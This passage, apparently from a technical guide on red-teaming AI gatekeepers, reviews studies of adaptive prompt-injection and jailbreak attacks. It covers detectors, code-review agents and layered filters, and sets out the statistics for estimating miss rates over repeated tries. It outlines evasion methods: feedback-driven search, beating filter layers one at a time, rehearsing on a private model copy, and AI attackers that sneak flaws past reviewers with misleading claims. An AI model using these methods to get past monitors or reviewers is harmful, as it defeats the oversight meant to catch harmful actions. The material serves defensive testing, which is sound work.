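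| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the test stopped. (The conference abstract gives slightly higher final figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Extra tries alone could explain some of the rise, so Jain and colleagues tested whether learning mattered. In three scenarios, attackers with 15 tries succeeded in 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and in none of 36 when they couldn't. Although the sample is small, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. An operator therefore can't imitate an adaptive attacker by running a fixed list of attacks many times.

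The models had severe weaknesses that the overall averages did not show. In a follow-up with 60 battles per model, attackers got Gemini to make the wrong decision about the research paper 47 times but never succeeded with Opus. They extracted the secret from Opus 38 times and from Gemini 12 times. An attacker who wants to cause one particular harm will succeed at the rate for that harm, which may be several times the average.

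Successful attacks were also quite specific to their target. When Jain and colleagues replayed them, 67% of trials succeeded against the same model, compared with 12% against a different model. Old attacks are useful for checking that a known vulnerability stays fixed, but they are a poor test of a new gatekeeper.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% in its designers' test to 96%.

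Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors, gatekeepers that read incoming text and block it if it looks like an attack. Three are small classifiers trained on known attacks, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues tested them with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks. The attacker could change only text in the data the agent read, such as a calendar entry. A language model generated the attack text and revised it using feedback that included the agent's response and the detector's verdict and confidence score, with a limit of 800 queries for each target.

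| Detector | Fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

With Gemini as the agent, attacks succeeded on at least 90% of targets against three of the four detectors, and on 71% against PIGuard. An attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and the agent then followed it, so the detectors' own miss rates were at least this high. PIGuard did better than the others, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as with no detector.

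The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, while the adaptive attack succeeded on 75% of targets. Testing only the fixed attack would have made even a detector that did nothing look perfect.

These percentages are shares of targets broken within 800 tries, so an operator using them in the formula for yearly loss should multiply them by the number of determined attackers, not the number of submissions.

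The detectors are also simpler than a large model that reasons about each action, so the percentages do not apply directly to an approver such as the one in Claude Code. They do show that a near-zero result means little when the attacker could not adapt.

### How realistic such attackers are

Few real attackers can see a detector's confidence score, and a live service might notice somebody submitting 800 versions of the same attack. Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence is to break. They follow a convention from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. That standard is too strict for an operator who faces only casual attackers.

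But unusual access explains only part of the result. Against the four detectors with Gemini, the median successful search needed between 21 and 46 queries. Another of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request to check whether hidden instructions are driving its actions. With a Llama model as the agent, the search beat MELON on 76% of targets even without being told how the defence worked, and on 95% with full knowledge of it.

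Attackers can often practise in private, as they did with the commercial code reviewers described earlier. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained and set against an AI agent running a real vending machine in the company's office. The attacker model had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

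Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their figures support this more for some detectors than for others. With Gemini, PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 30% to zero and Protect AI halved it, while the other two detectors made little difference. An operator can reasonably count the casual attacks a detector blocks when estimating risk, but should estimate separately how many attackers will adapt.

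### People and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. A typical individual would not necessarily have outperformed the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

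Automated attackers have improved since then. In scenarios from another 2025 contest, GPT-Red found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than human red-teamers had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that attacks from that contest's platform now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Those attacks were developed against other models, and the replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that transferred attacks often fail for that reason alone. Kurakin and colleagues built a team of AI agents that share notes as they search for attacks, and it still got injections past the most robust models they tested. Every model became easier to attack as the attacking model became more capable. A test result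 therefore depends partly on the attacker and will go out of date as attackers improve.

### A plan for the test

Before the test begins, the operator should write down what the attackers may know, see, change and spend. This invented example is for a gatekeeper that reviews code.

| Condition | Choice made in advance |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model, its instructions and its threshold |
| Feedback | The verdict and the stated reasons |
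| Channels | Everything the author of a pull request can write |
| Budget | 100 tries per target, over two weeks |
| Skill | Three experienced people and two attacker models |
| Targets | 40 harmful changes, covering four kinds of harm |
| Success | The change passes review and the harm works in a sandbox |

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker. The first sees only the gatekeeper's decisions, the second also knows the questions it answers, and the third buys access to the same model and practises offline. An operator who uses a commercial model should normally test against the third, because anyone can buy that access. Keeping the instructions secret may slow an attacker down, but the test should not rely on it.

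The operator should record how many targets the attackers have broken after each number of tries. If the count is still rising when the test ends, the test was too short to show what a more patient attacker could do. A count that has levelled off suggests that more tries would not help, but does not prove it. For the defence in *AttriGuard* (2026), raising the limit from 200 queries to 500 did not increase the attack success rate. But in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds, long enough to pass a 200-round test, and then failed almost completely.

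Operators who cannot train an automated attacker like GPT-Red may have trouble finding a good one. Kurakin and colleagues report that researchers rarely release theirs, for fear of misuse, and that the only public one they could rerun had very little success even on older models. An attacker model may also refuse to write certain attacks, which makes the gatekeeper look safer than it is. It is sensible to first try the red team on a gatekeeper that others have already broken. If the team can't break that one, its failure to break the new one is little evidence that the new one is secure.

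Using several attackers also helps. In tests by Jain and colleagues, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs against each defender as the best one alone, though this took three times as many battles. At least some of the attackers should be people, because they can notice a route the test plan left out.

**Checking successes.** An attack counts only if the item that passed would still do the harm. Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmful requests so that the message asked only why somebody might make such a request. GPT-6 Astra then passed 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, passing a question about motives is not necessarily a mistake. Automatic scoring can also count false successes. Some of Jain and colleagues' checks could count the approval of code that the model had already repaired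 as a successful attack. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. Testers should also confirm that the attacker changed only the permitted channels.

An attack can also succeed by luck, and the one that did best in the first runs was probably somewhat lucky. After choosing the strongest attack, the operator should run it again on the same gatekeeper and count only the new runs. If it gets past the gatekeeper in 15 of 20 new runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 53% to 89%, so the worst-case miss rate is at least about 53%.

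**Reporting.** A test report should give the strongest attack for each kind of harm, with the number of tries, the hours and the money it took. An average over all testers can be badly misleading. In one scenario of the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9% of submissions succeeded with no detector and 24% succeeded with PromptGuard. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and the difference more likely reflects who took part and how often they submitted. The report should also give the false-alarm rate at the threshold used in the test.

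Before anyone has a result to defend, the operator should decide what result will block deployment. Suppose the red team breaks 12 of the 40 targets, or 30%. If the hypothetical company's later controls fail 10% of the time and it loses $2 million per success, each determined attacker would cost it at least 0.3 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $60,000, on average. Its yearly budget of $100,000 covers one such attacker but not two, so it could decide beforehand that this result will block deployment if it expects two or more a year. For harm that the company could not survive, one verified success should be enough to block deployment.

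If the developers fix the weaknesses, the next test needs targets they have not seen and attackers who are free to look for new routes. A clean result alone should never be enough for approval, because it sets no upper limit on the miss rate. Before deploying, the company should also work out what it would lose if a later attacker got every item past the gatekeeper, and whether its other controls keep that loss within the budget.

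## Accounting for repeated tries and for what refusals reveal

An attacker whose submission fails can usually send another. The chance of getting through at least once grows with the number of tries, and it grows faster if each refusal helps the attacker improve the next attempt.

### Success within k tries

Let p be the chance that one try gets past the gatekeeper. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Hence

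chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a miss rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of success.

| Miss rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When k × p is well below 1, the chance of success is close to k × p. To keep that chance at a chosen level P, the operator needs a miss rate per try of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k). The hypothetical company from the earlier calculations could tolerate a 0.25% chance that an attack gets past its gatekeeper. If each attack consists of up to 100 tries by one person, the miss rate per try has to be below about 0.0025%.

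Confusing attackers with submissions in the formula for yearly loss can cause a large error. Suppose two attackers send up to 100 submissions each, and 1% of submissions get through. Each attacker then has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so the expected number of successful attackers is about 1.3. An operator who counted two attacks and multiplied by the 1% miss rate would expect 0.02.

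### Why real tries are not independent

When some targets are harder than others and the attacker doesn't learn, putting the average miss rate into the formula overstates the attacker's success. Suppose a gatekeeper passes 2% of tries on half of the harmful changes it sees and never passes the other half. Its average miss rate is 1%, but 100 tries on each change would get only 43% of the changes through, because no number of tries works on the hard half.

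Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect, as Jain and colleagues showed experimentally. The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction, so the operator has to measure success for several different numbers of tries.

A few developers publish such measurements for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan after 1, 10 and 100 tries. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from a test where the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for that model and Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which stops at 15 tries.

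| Model | Success on one try | Success after more tries | Formula, from the one-try rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

With 100 or 200 tries, the formula is much too pessimistic. The results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are closer to what it predicts, but rounding affects rates this small, and the Fable figures are based on five successes in 7,124 runs.

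The newer benchmark also replays attacks that people wrote against other models, so it doesn't measure how well an attacker could do by adapting to Fable, but its results are still useful for comparing models. After 15 tries, the attack success rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most. For Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

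Buyers often can't make this comparison from the developers' own documents. VentureBeat compared those documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 tries, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta showed no results by number of tries. These figures all measure whether an agent obeys injected text, so an operator cannot use them as a gatekeeper's miss rate.

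A safeguard's apparent value depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Anthropic reports tests in which an attacker model from Gray Swan had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without probes that check whatever the agent reads for injected instructions.

| Attacker and safeguard | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios broken within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
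| Earlier attacker, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, no probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the tries that would otherwise have succeeded, but they saved only two of 40 scenarios. A safeguard like this is much more useful when something else limits the number of tries.

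These figures describe Anthropic's whole system, not Fable 5.1 alone. Another classifier diverted most of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and when the probes were not in use, that model produced the response in every successful attack. Gray Swan had also trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage that few real attackers would have.

### Predicting the result of many tries

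Running thousands of tries on every target is expensive, so an operator may want to predict the result from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this by modelling how the targets differ. They give each target its own fixed chance of success per try, and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for proportions. If S(n) is the share of targets broken after n tries, the share after a larger number N is approximately

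S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n / N)^α

The exponent α comes from how the observed successes are spread over the targets. It is small when many targets are very hard to break, and the share broken then rises slowly.

For Opus 4.5, the share of attacks that failed fell from 66.4% after 10 tries to 37% after 100. The second figure is 0.56 times the first, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. If another tenfold increase in tries had the same effect, about 21% of attacks would still fail after 1,000 tries and about 79% would succeed.

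In jailbreak tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per target to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. An operator who uses single tries to compare gatekeepers or choose a red team's methods may therefore pick the wrong ones.

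*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of a model that will receive far more inputs than anyone can test. Even if no test input produces the bad behaviour, some may have been closer to producing it than others. The researchers estimate each input's chance of producing the behaviour, for example by running the same input hundreds of times, and then study only the highest chances.

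For a gatekeeper, the procedure would be:

1. Run the gatekeeper many times on each harmful test item, and record the share of runs p in which the item passes.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of items that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score back to a probability. This estimates the pass rate of the most successful item among n.

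The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of a few standard distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

In an invented example fitted to two points instead of ten, the most successful of 1,000 harmful items passes in 1% of runs and the tenth most successful in 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 4.6 and 6.9, so −ln p shrinks by a third when the sample grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 3.1 and then 2.0. The most successful item among 10,000 should then pass about 4.6% of the time, and the most successful among 100,000 about 13%. An attacker who found that last item could keep resubmitting it.

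The chance that at least one of n different items gets through is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the repeated-tries formula when every item has the same p. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single item is likely to get through.

They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a problem that will appear within a week from one that may never appear, but too rough to show that a gatekeeper meets a ceiling of 0.25%.

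The forecast fails when future inputs come from a different source than the test items. Jones and colleagues kept the source the same and did not study attackers who adapt. The old data don't indicate how well a new kind of attack will work. The method also needs some items that pass occasionally, because there is no line to fit if the gatekeeper blocks every item in every run. Even a large enough test can miss the most extreme cases. The fit uses only ten items, so replacing one or two can change the forecast a good deal.

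The same limit applies to public challenges. After 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed, Willison (2026) pointed out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for further attempts of the same kind.

### What attackers learn from a code reviewer

A code reviewer normally explains why it rejected a change so that the author can fix it. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues measured how much those explanations help an attacker. They collected 159 publicly disclosed and since-fixed flaws from 132 software projects, and for each flaw they had a working exploit, a program that triggers the harm.

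The attacker and the reviewer were both Claude Code running Sonnet 5, and the reviewer could run the code. The attacker first submitted a pull request that reintroduced the flaw, with a neutral description. It had five rounds in all, and after each rejection it could change only the code. It usually fixed the problem the reviewer had named but left another way to do the same harm. In one case, the reviewer objected that a file server would let visitors access files outside the permitted folder. The attacker blocked the route the reviewer had described, and the reviewer approved the change although a second route was still open.

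An attack counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit still worked on it. The exploit also had to fail on the developers' original fix, which shows that it tested the same security problem. A researcher judged the successful attacks and the original fixes without knowing which was which. Excluding two uncertain cases, 61 of 64 judgements agreed with the exploit results.

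| Round | Flaws not yet approved | New successes | Success rate in this round | Total success rate | Formula, from round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 10 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 149 | 12 | 8.1% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 137 | 4 | 2.9% | 16.4% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 133 | 4 | 3.0% | 18.9% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 129 | 3 | 2.3% | 20.8% | 27.7% |

The final success rate of 20.8% is below the formula's 28%. This gap is weak evidence, since ten successes in round one are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 11%, for which the formula gives 16% to 45%. The decline over the rounds is stronger evidence. The attacker succeeded with 7.1% of submissions in the first two rounds and 2.8% in the last three, probably because the remaining flaws were harder to hide.

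With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the attacker succeeded on 15.7% of the flaws. Attacks that changed only descriptions or comments did much worse. The best of them succeeded on 8.2% of the flaws with Sonnet 5 and 1.3% with GPT-5.5. It was based on the method that Alexopoulos and colleagues had used to get 32 of 33 attacks past two reviewers. The reviewers in the new test could run the code and were told to inspect every changed part themselves, which may partly explain why the success rate was lower than in the earlier test.

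Gong and colleagues then varied what the attacker could see and edit, with Sonnet 5 as the reviewer.

| What the attacker saw | What the attacker could edit | Flaws approved, of 159 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Code | 19 | 11.9% |
| Verdict and location of the problem | Code | 25 | 15.7% |
| Verdict, location and explanation | Code | 33 | 20.8% |
| Verdict, location and explanation | Code and replies to the reviewer | 36 | 22.6% |
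| Verdict, location and explanation | Code and description | 41 | 25.8% |
| Verdict, location and explanation | Code, description and replies | 70 | 44.0% |

With full feedback, the attacker succeeded on all 19 flaws that had worked with a bare verdict, and on 14 more. Adding only the location, or letting the attacker edit only one of the two kinds of text, made differences small enough to be due to chance. Letting it edit both more than doubled the success rate. In one case the attacker made a partial repair and wrote that existing code covered the rest. The reviewer accepted this claim without tracing what that code checked.

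Luck also affected which attacks succeeded. The attacker with the most freedom got 50 flaws approved that the code-only attacker had not, but failed on 13 of the 33 that the code-only attacker had got approved. Someone who ran both attacks would have got 83 of the 159 flaws approved, or 52%. A single series of five rounds therefore understates what an attacker who keeps trying can achieve.

### Stronger reviews and what they cost

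Gong and colleagues also tested five stronger kinds of review on the 33 flaws that the code-only attacker had got approved. The attacker again had five rounds and full feedback. The costs are for reviewing all 33.

| Review | Attacks stopped after one round | Attacks stopped after five rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review, Sonnet 5 | 23 | 0 | $12 |
| Same instructions, Fable 5.1 | 26 | 18 | $96 |
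| Adds a conventional code scanner | 22 | 20 | $50 |
| Re-examines the whole change each round | 28 | 22 | $53 |
| Checks whether the underlying harm is still possible | 26 | 23 | $52 |
| Has the working exploit to run | 30 | 29 | $73 |

Of the reviews an operator could realistically use, the one that checked for the underlying harm stopped the most attacks. It cost about $1.20 more per pull request than the original review. Some of its misses occurred because the reviewer checked for the wrong harm. The last review in the table is idealised, since an operator rarely has an exploit for a flaw that nobody has reported. It still missed four attacks.

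These results probably overstate the benefit of the stronger reviews. The original review scores zero only because the researchers chose the 33 attacks that had beaten it, and a second run would probably have stopped some of them. When the attacker could reply to the original reviewer, which should only have helped the attacker, it failed on 16 of the same 33 flaws. Stopping 18 attacks, as Fable 5.1 did, may therefore be little better than running the original review again. The researchers also did not test the stronger reviews on the other 126 flaws, some of which might have got past them.

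The evidence on false alarms is thin too. All six kinds of review approved the developers' original fixes for the 33 flaws, so the 198 reviews produced no false alarms. But they covered only 33 distinct fixes, so by the rule of three the false-alarm rate on such fixes could still be as high as about 9%. These fixes were also finished security repairs that the projects had already accepted. Ordinary changes are often unfinished or badly explained, and might cause many more false alarms.

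### Limiting tries and feedback

A cap on tries does much more against attackers who need hundreds of tries than against those who succeed within a few. If Gong and colleagues had stopped the code-only attacker after two rounds, it would still have had 22 of its 33 successes. The attacker that could also edit text would have had 47 of its 70.

Honest authors often need several tries too, and their refusals aren't independent either. If a harmless change looks dangerous to the model once, it probably will again, so a cap on tries mainly blocks people whose changes the model keeps misjudging. Sending the case to a person after the last permitted try is fairer than rejecting it, and Claude Code's auto mode does something similar after repeated refusals. The operator should count tries across pull requests that make much the same change, because otherwise an attacker can reset the count by closing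 one and opening another. Ordinary software can also store each verdict and return it whenever someone resubmits identical code, so that resubmitting can't produce a different verdict by chance.

A cap on repeated submissions works only if the operator can tell when two submissions come from the same person. Anthropic, for example, makes organisations apply through a verification programme before they can use Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Identity checks like this take honest users' time, require them to hand over personal information, and exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous. They would heavily burden an open-source project that depends on occasional volunteers. They also fail when an attacker has taken over a verified person's account.

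The operator could charge for failed tries by taking a deposit and returning it unless the gatekeeper rejects the submission. If the deposit were $5, the miss rate 1% and the tries independent, an attacker would lose about $500 on average before succeeding. An honest user facing a 5% false-alarm rate would lose an average of 25 cents per submission. But $500 won't deter an attacker who expects to gain $50,000, and even a small deposit may discourage volunteers and people in poorer countries.

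Delaying every verdict by a day would stretch 100 successive tries over more than three months, giving staff time to notice the pattern. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. An honest author who needed three rounds would wait three days. Delay does little against someone who submits many versions at once, and it is impractical for an approver that must judge an agent's commands while the agent works.

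Giving only the verdict, without an explanation, cut successful attacks from 33 to 19, or by 42%. It may hinder honest authors even more. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents tried to repair 100 changes that a reviewer had correctly rejected. The agents resolved 21% when they saw an explanation and 8% when they saw only the verdict, a drop of 62%. The two experiments used different material, so the comparison is rough.

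Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems and withholding the location and explanation once a security problem appears. But a suddenly terse refusal shows the attacker that the reviewer has noticed something, and honest developers may need the most help with security problems. The reviewer could instead send its full explanation to a project maintainer, who would decide how much to pass on. This takes staff time, but only for changes the reviewer rejects on security grounds.

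An attacker can exploit a reviewer that checks only whether its last objection was fixed. The original reviewer already started each round in a fresh session with instructions to inspect every changed part, but it could read the earlier discussion. Telling it to re-examine the whole change every round stopped 22 of the 33 attacks, at more than four times the cost. Honest authors would wait longer and might receive new objections after fixing everything raised in the first review.

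### When the attacker has a private copy

Most of these limits depend on the attacker having to learn from the live gatekeeper. An attacker who can buy the same model and run it with the same instructions can make the first hundred tries in private for whatever the model's provider charges. Those tries face no cap, delay or identity check, and every refusal comes with a full explanation.

The copy doesn't have to be exact. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent, using attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios within ten tries. With auto mode on, none succeeded, but the attackers had not practised against it.

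Full re-review and checks for the underlying harm still help somewhat, because the attacker has to beat them in rehearsal too. Terse refusals and caps on tries still slow down people who don't have a copy to practise on. Against attackers who could have practised, the operator should use the pass rate of a rehearsed attack as the miss rate for a single try, even if the live system allows only one.

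## Adding further model-based checks

An operator whose gatekeeper misses too many attacks can have a second model check the same items. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the two verdicts and on how often both models make the same mistake.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose one check has a miss rate of m₁ and a false-alarm rate of f₁, and another has m₂ and f₂. If either check may block an item, a harmful item gets through only when both miss it. Provided the checks fail independently,

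miss rate = m₁ × m₂

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If the system blocks only when both checks agree, the two formulas change places:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

In this invented example, each check misses 10% of harmful items and blocks 5% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 5% |
| Two checks, either may block | 1% | 9.75% |
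| Two checks, both must agree to block | 19% | 0.25% |
| Three checks, the majority decides | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Claude Code's auto mode follows the third row, since its reasoning stage can only cancel blocks. The majority rule looks best because it reduces both errors, but it also assumes that the checks err independently. If all the checks made exactly the same mistakes, every rule in the table would give error rates of 10% and 5%, while using two or three times the compute of one check.

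Letting either check block works partly by making the system stricter, which an operator could also do by lowering the threshold of a single check. A fair comparison therefore holds the false-alarm rate fixed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's misuse filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set each text classifier and each combination to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compared how many attacks got through.

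The rules also differ in running costs. A second check meant to catch misses has to run on everything the first one passes, which is nearly all the traffic, while one meant to cancel false alarms runs only on what the first one flags.

### How shared failures erase the gain

Suppose two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful items, and 80 of those misses are the same items, perhaps because the evidence of harm is missing from the text that both models read. Each check's other 20 misses fall independently among the remaining 920 items, so on average only 0.4 of those items are missed by both. Both checks therefore miss about 8% of the harmful items, whereas multiplying their 10% miss rates would have predicted 1%.

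A formula that holds with or without independence is

miss rate of the pair = m₁ × share of the first check's misses that the second also misses

Two independent checks, each with a miss rate of 5%, would just meet the hypothetical company's ceiling of 0.25%. If the second check missed half of what the first one missed, the pair's miss rate would be 2.5%, ten times the ceiling.

An operator can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by running both on the same labelled harmful items. Only the items that the first check misses count towards this measurement, and there may be very few. For example, auto mode missed 9 of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's set. Even if a second check caught all 9, its true miss rate on actions that get past the first could be as high as 28%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

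### Where shared failures come from

A second check that reads the same input as the first lacks the same information. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, most of auto mode's misses on hidden harm came from missing information, so a second model reading the same command would probably have missed them too. Any attacker's text in the input also reaches both checks.

Giving the checks different inputs can help, but researchers disagree about how to do it. A chatbot's filters can read the user's question, the model's answer, or both. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) kept the question away from the filter on answers, so that text that fooled the filter on questions would not reach it. Cunningham and colleagues instead used an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together, after attackers got a model to disguise its answers, sometimes so thoroughly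 that they made no sense without the question. An operator could run both kinds of filter. Cunningham and colleagues mention that option but tested the exchange classifier without a separate filter on answers.

Checks that share a base model are also likely to share failures. Asking the same model twice mostly removes random variation and leaves its consistent errors. Models from different developers should have fewer failures in common, and when Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on a different model, the attacks usually failed. But the attackers had practised against only one model, and some weaknesses are common to many. When Shahriar and colleagues added reassuring text to vulnerable code, all eight models they tested changed some of their verdicts.

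Checks trained on the same examples can also make the same mistakes. If the examples omit a kind of harm, or label it harmless, every classifier trained on them is likely to miss it.

As a remedy, Cunningham and colleagues tested a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes into a score for harmfulness. The guarded model has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that a probe on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

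They compared probes and text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. Combining two text classifiers improved the results only modestly. A probe combined with one of the text classifiers let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with that classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. This is notable because the probe had learned from much the same examples as the text classifiers, with labels supplied by another text classifier.

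The comparison somewhat favors the combinations, because the researchers chose the score weights on the same data they used for the test. The test also used recorded attacks, so it does not show how a probe performs against someone trying to evade it. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded monitors of this type. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. An operator who rents a model usually has no access to the internal numbers that a probe reads.

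### Attackers who take on the layers one at a time

Even if two checks rarely make the same ordinary mistakes, an adaptive attacker will look for an input that gets past both. McKenzie and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well layered safeguards withstand such attacks. They protected Qwen3-14B, a freely downloadable model, with one filter on questions and another on answers. The model's training to refuse harmful requests was a third layer.

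The best filter was Gemma 2, an ordinary language model, with a few worked examples in its instructions. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a specialised safety model that Google built from the same base. When Gemma 2 filtered both questions and answers, three ready-made attacks succeeded on 0% of the requests in ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. The researchers then built an attack that targeted each layer in turn, and it succeeded on 71% of them.

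That attacker could tell which layer had blocked each attempt, which can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In an invented example, three layers each independently let through one attempt in a hundred. An attacker working blind needs about a million attempts to get past all three, while one who can work on one layer at a time, and keep what succeeded, needs about 300.

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary of the same study, McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals from every layer look the same and take the same time. They also advise against using publicly available models as filters, since attackers can practise on them. Hiding the layers is only a partial defence, because an attack the researchers developed entirely on a substitute system still succeeded on 33% of requests against the real target.

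The researchers let the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defence because most services could tolerate far fewer refusals. But the filters were small and the same model did both jobs, which favoured the attacker. The 71% shows that a 0% result against ready-made attacks is very weak evidence about layered defences, but it is not an estimate for a commercial system with larger and more varied filters, which might block more attacks.

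### Anthropic's misuse filters, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it developed its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for questions and another for answers. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the system. It increased the computation needed to run the model it protected by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

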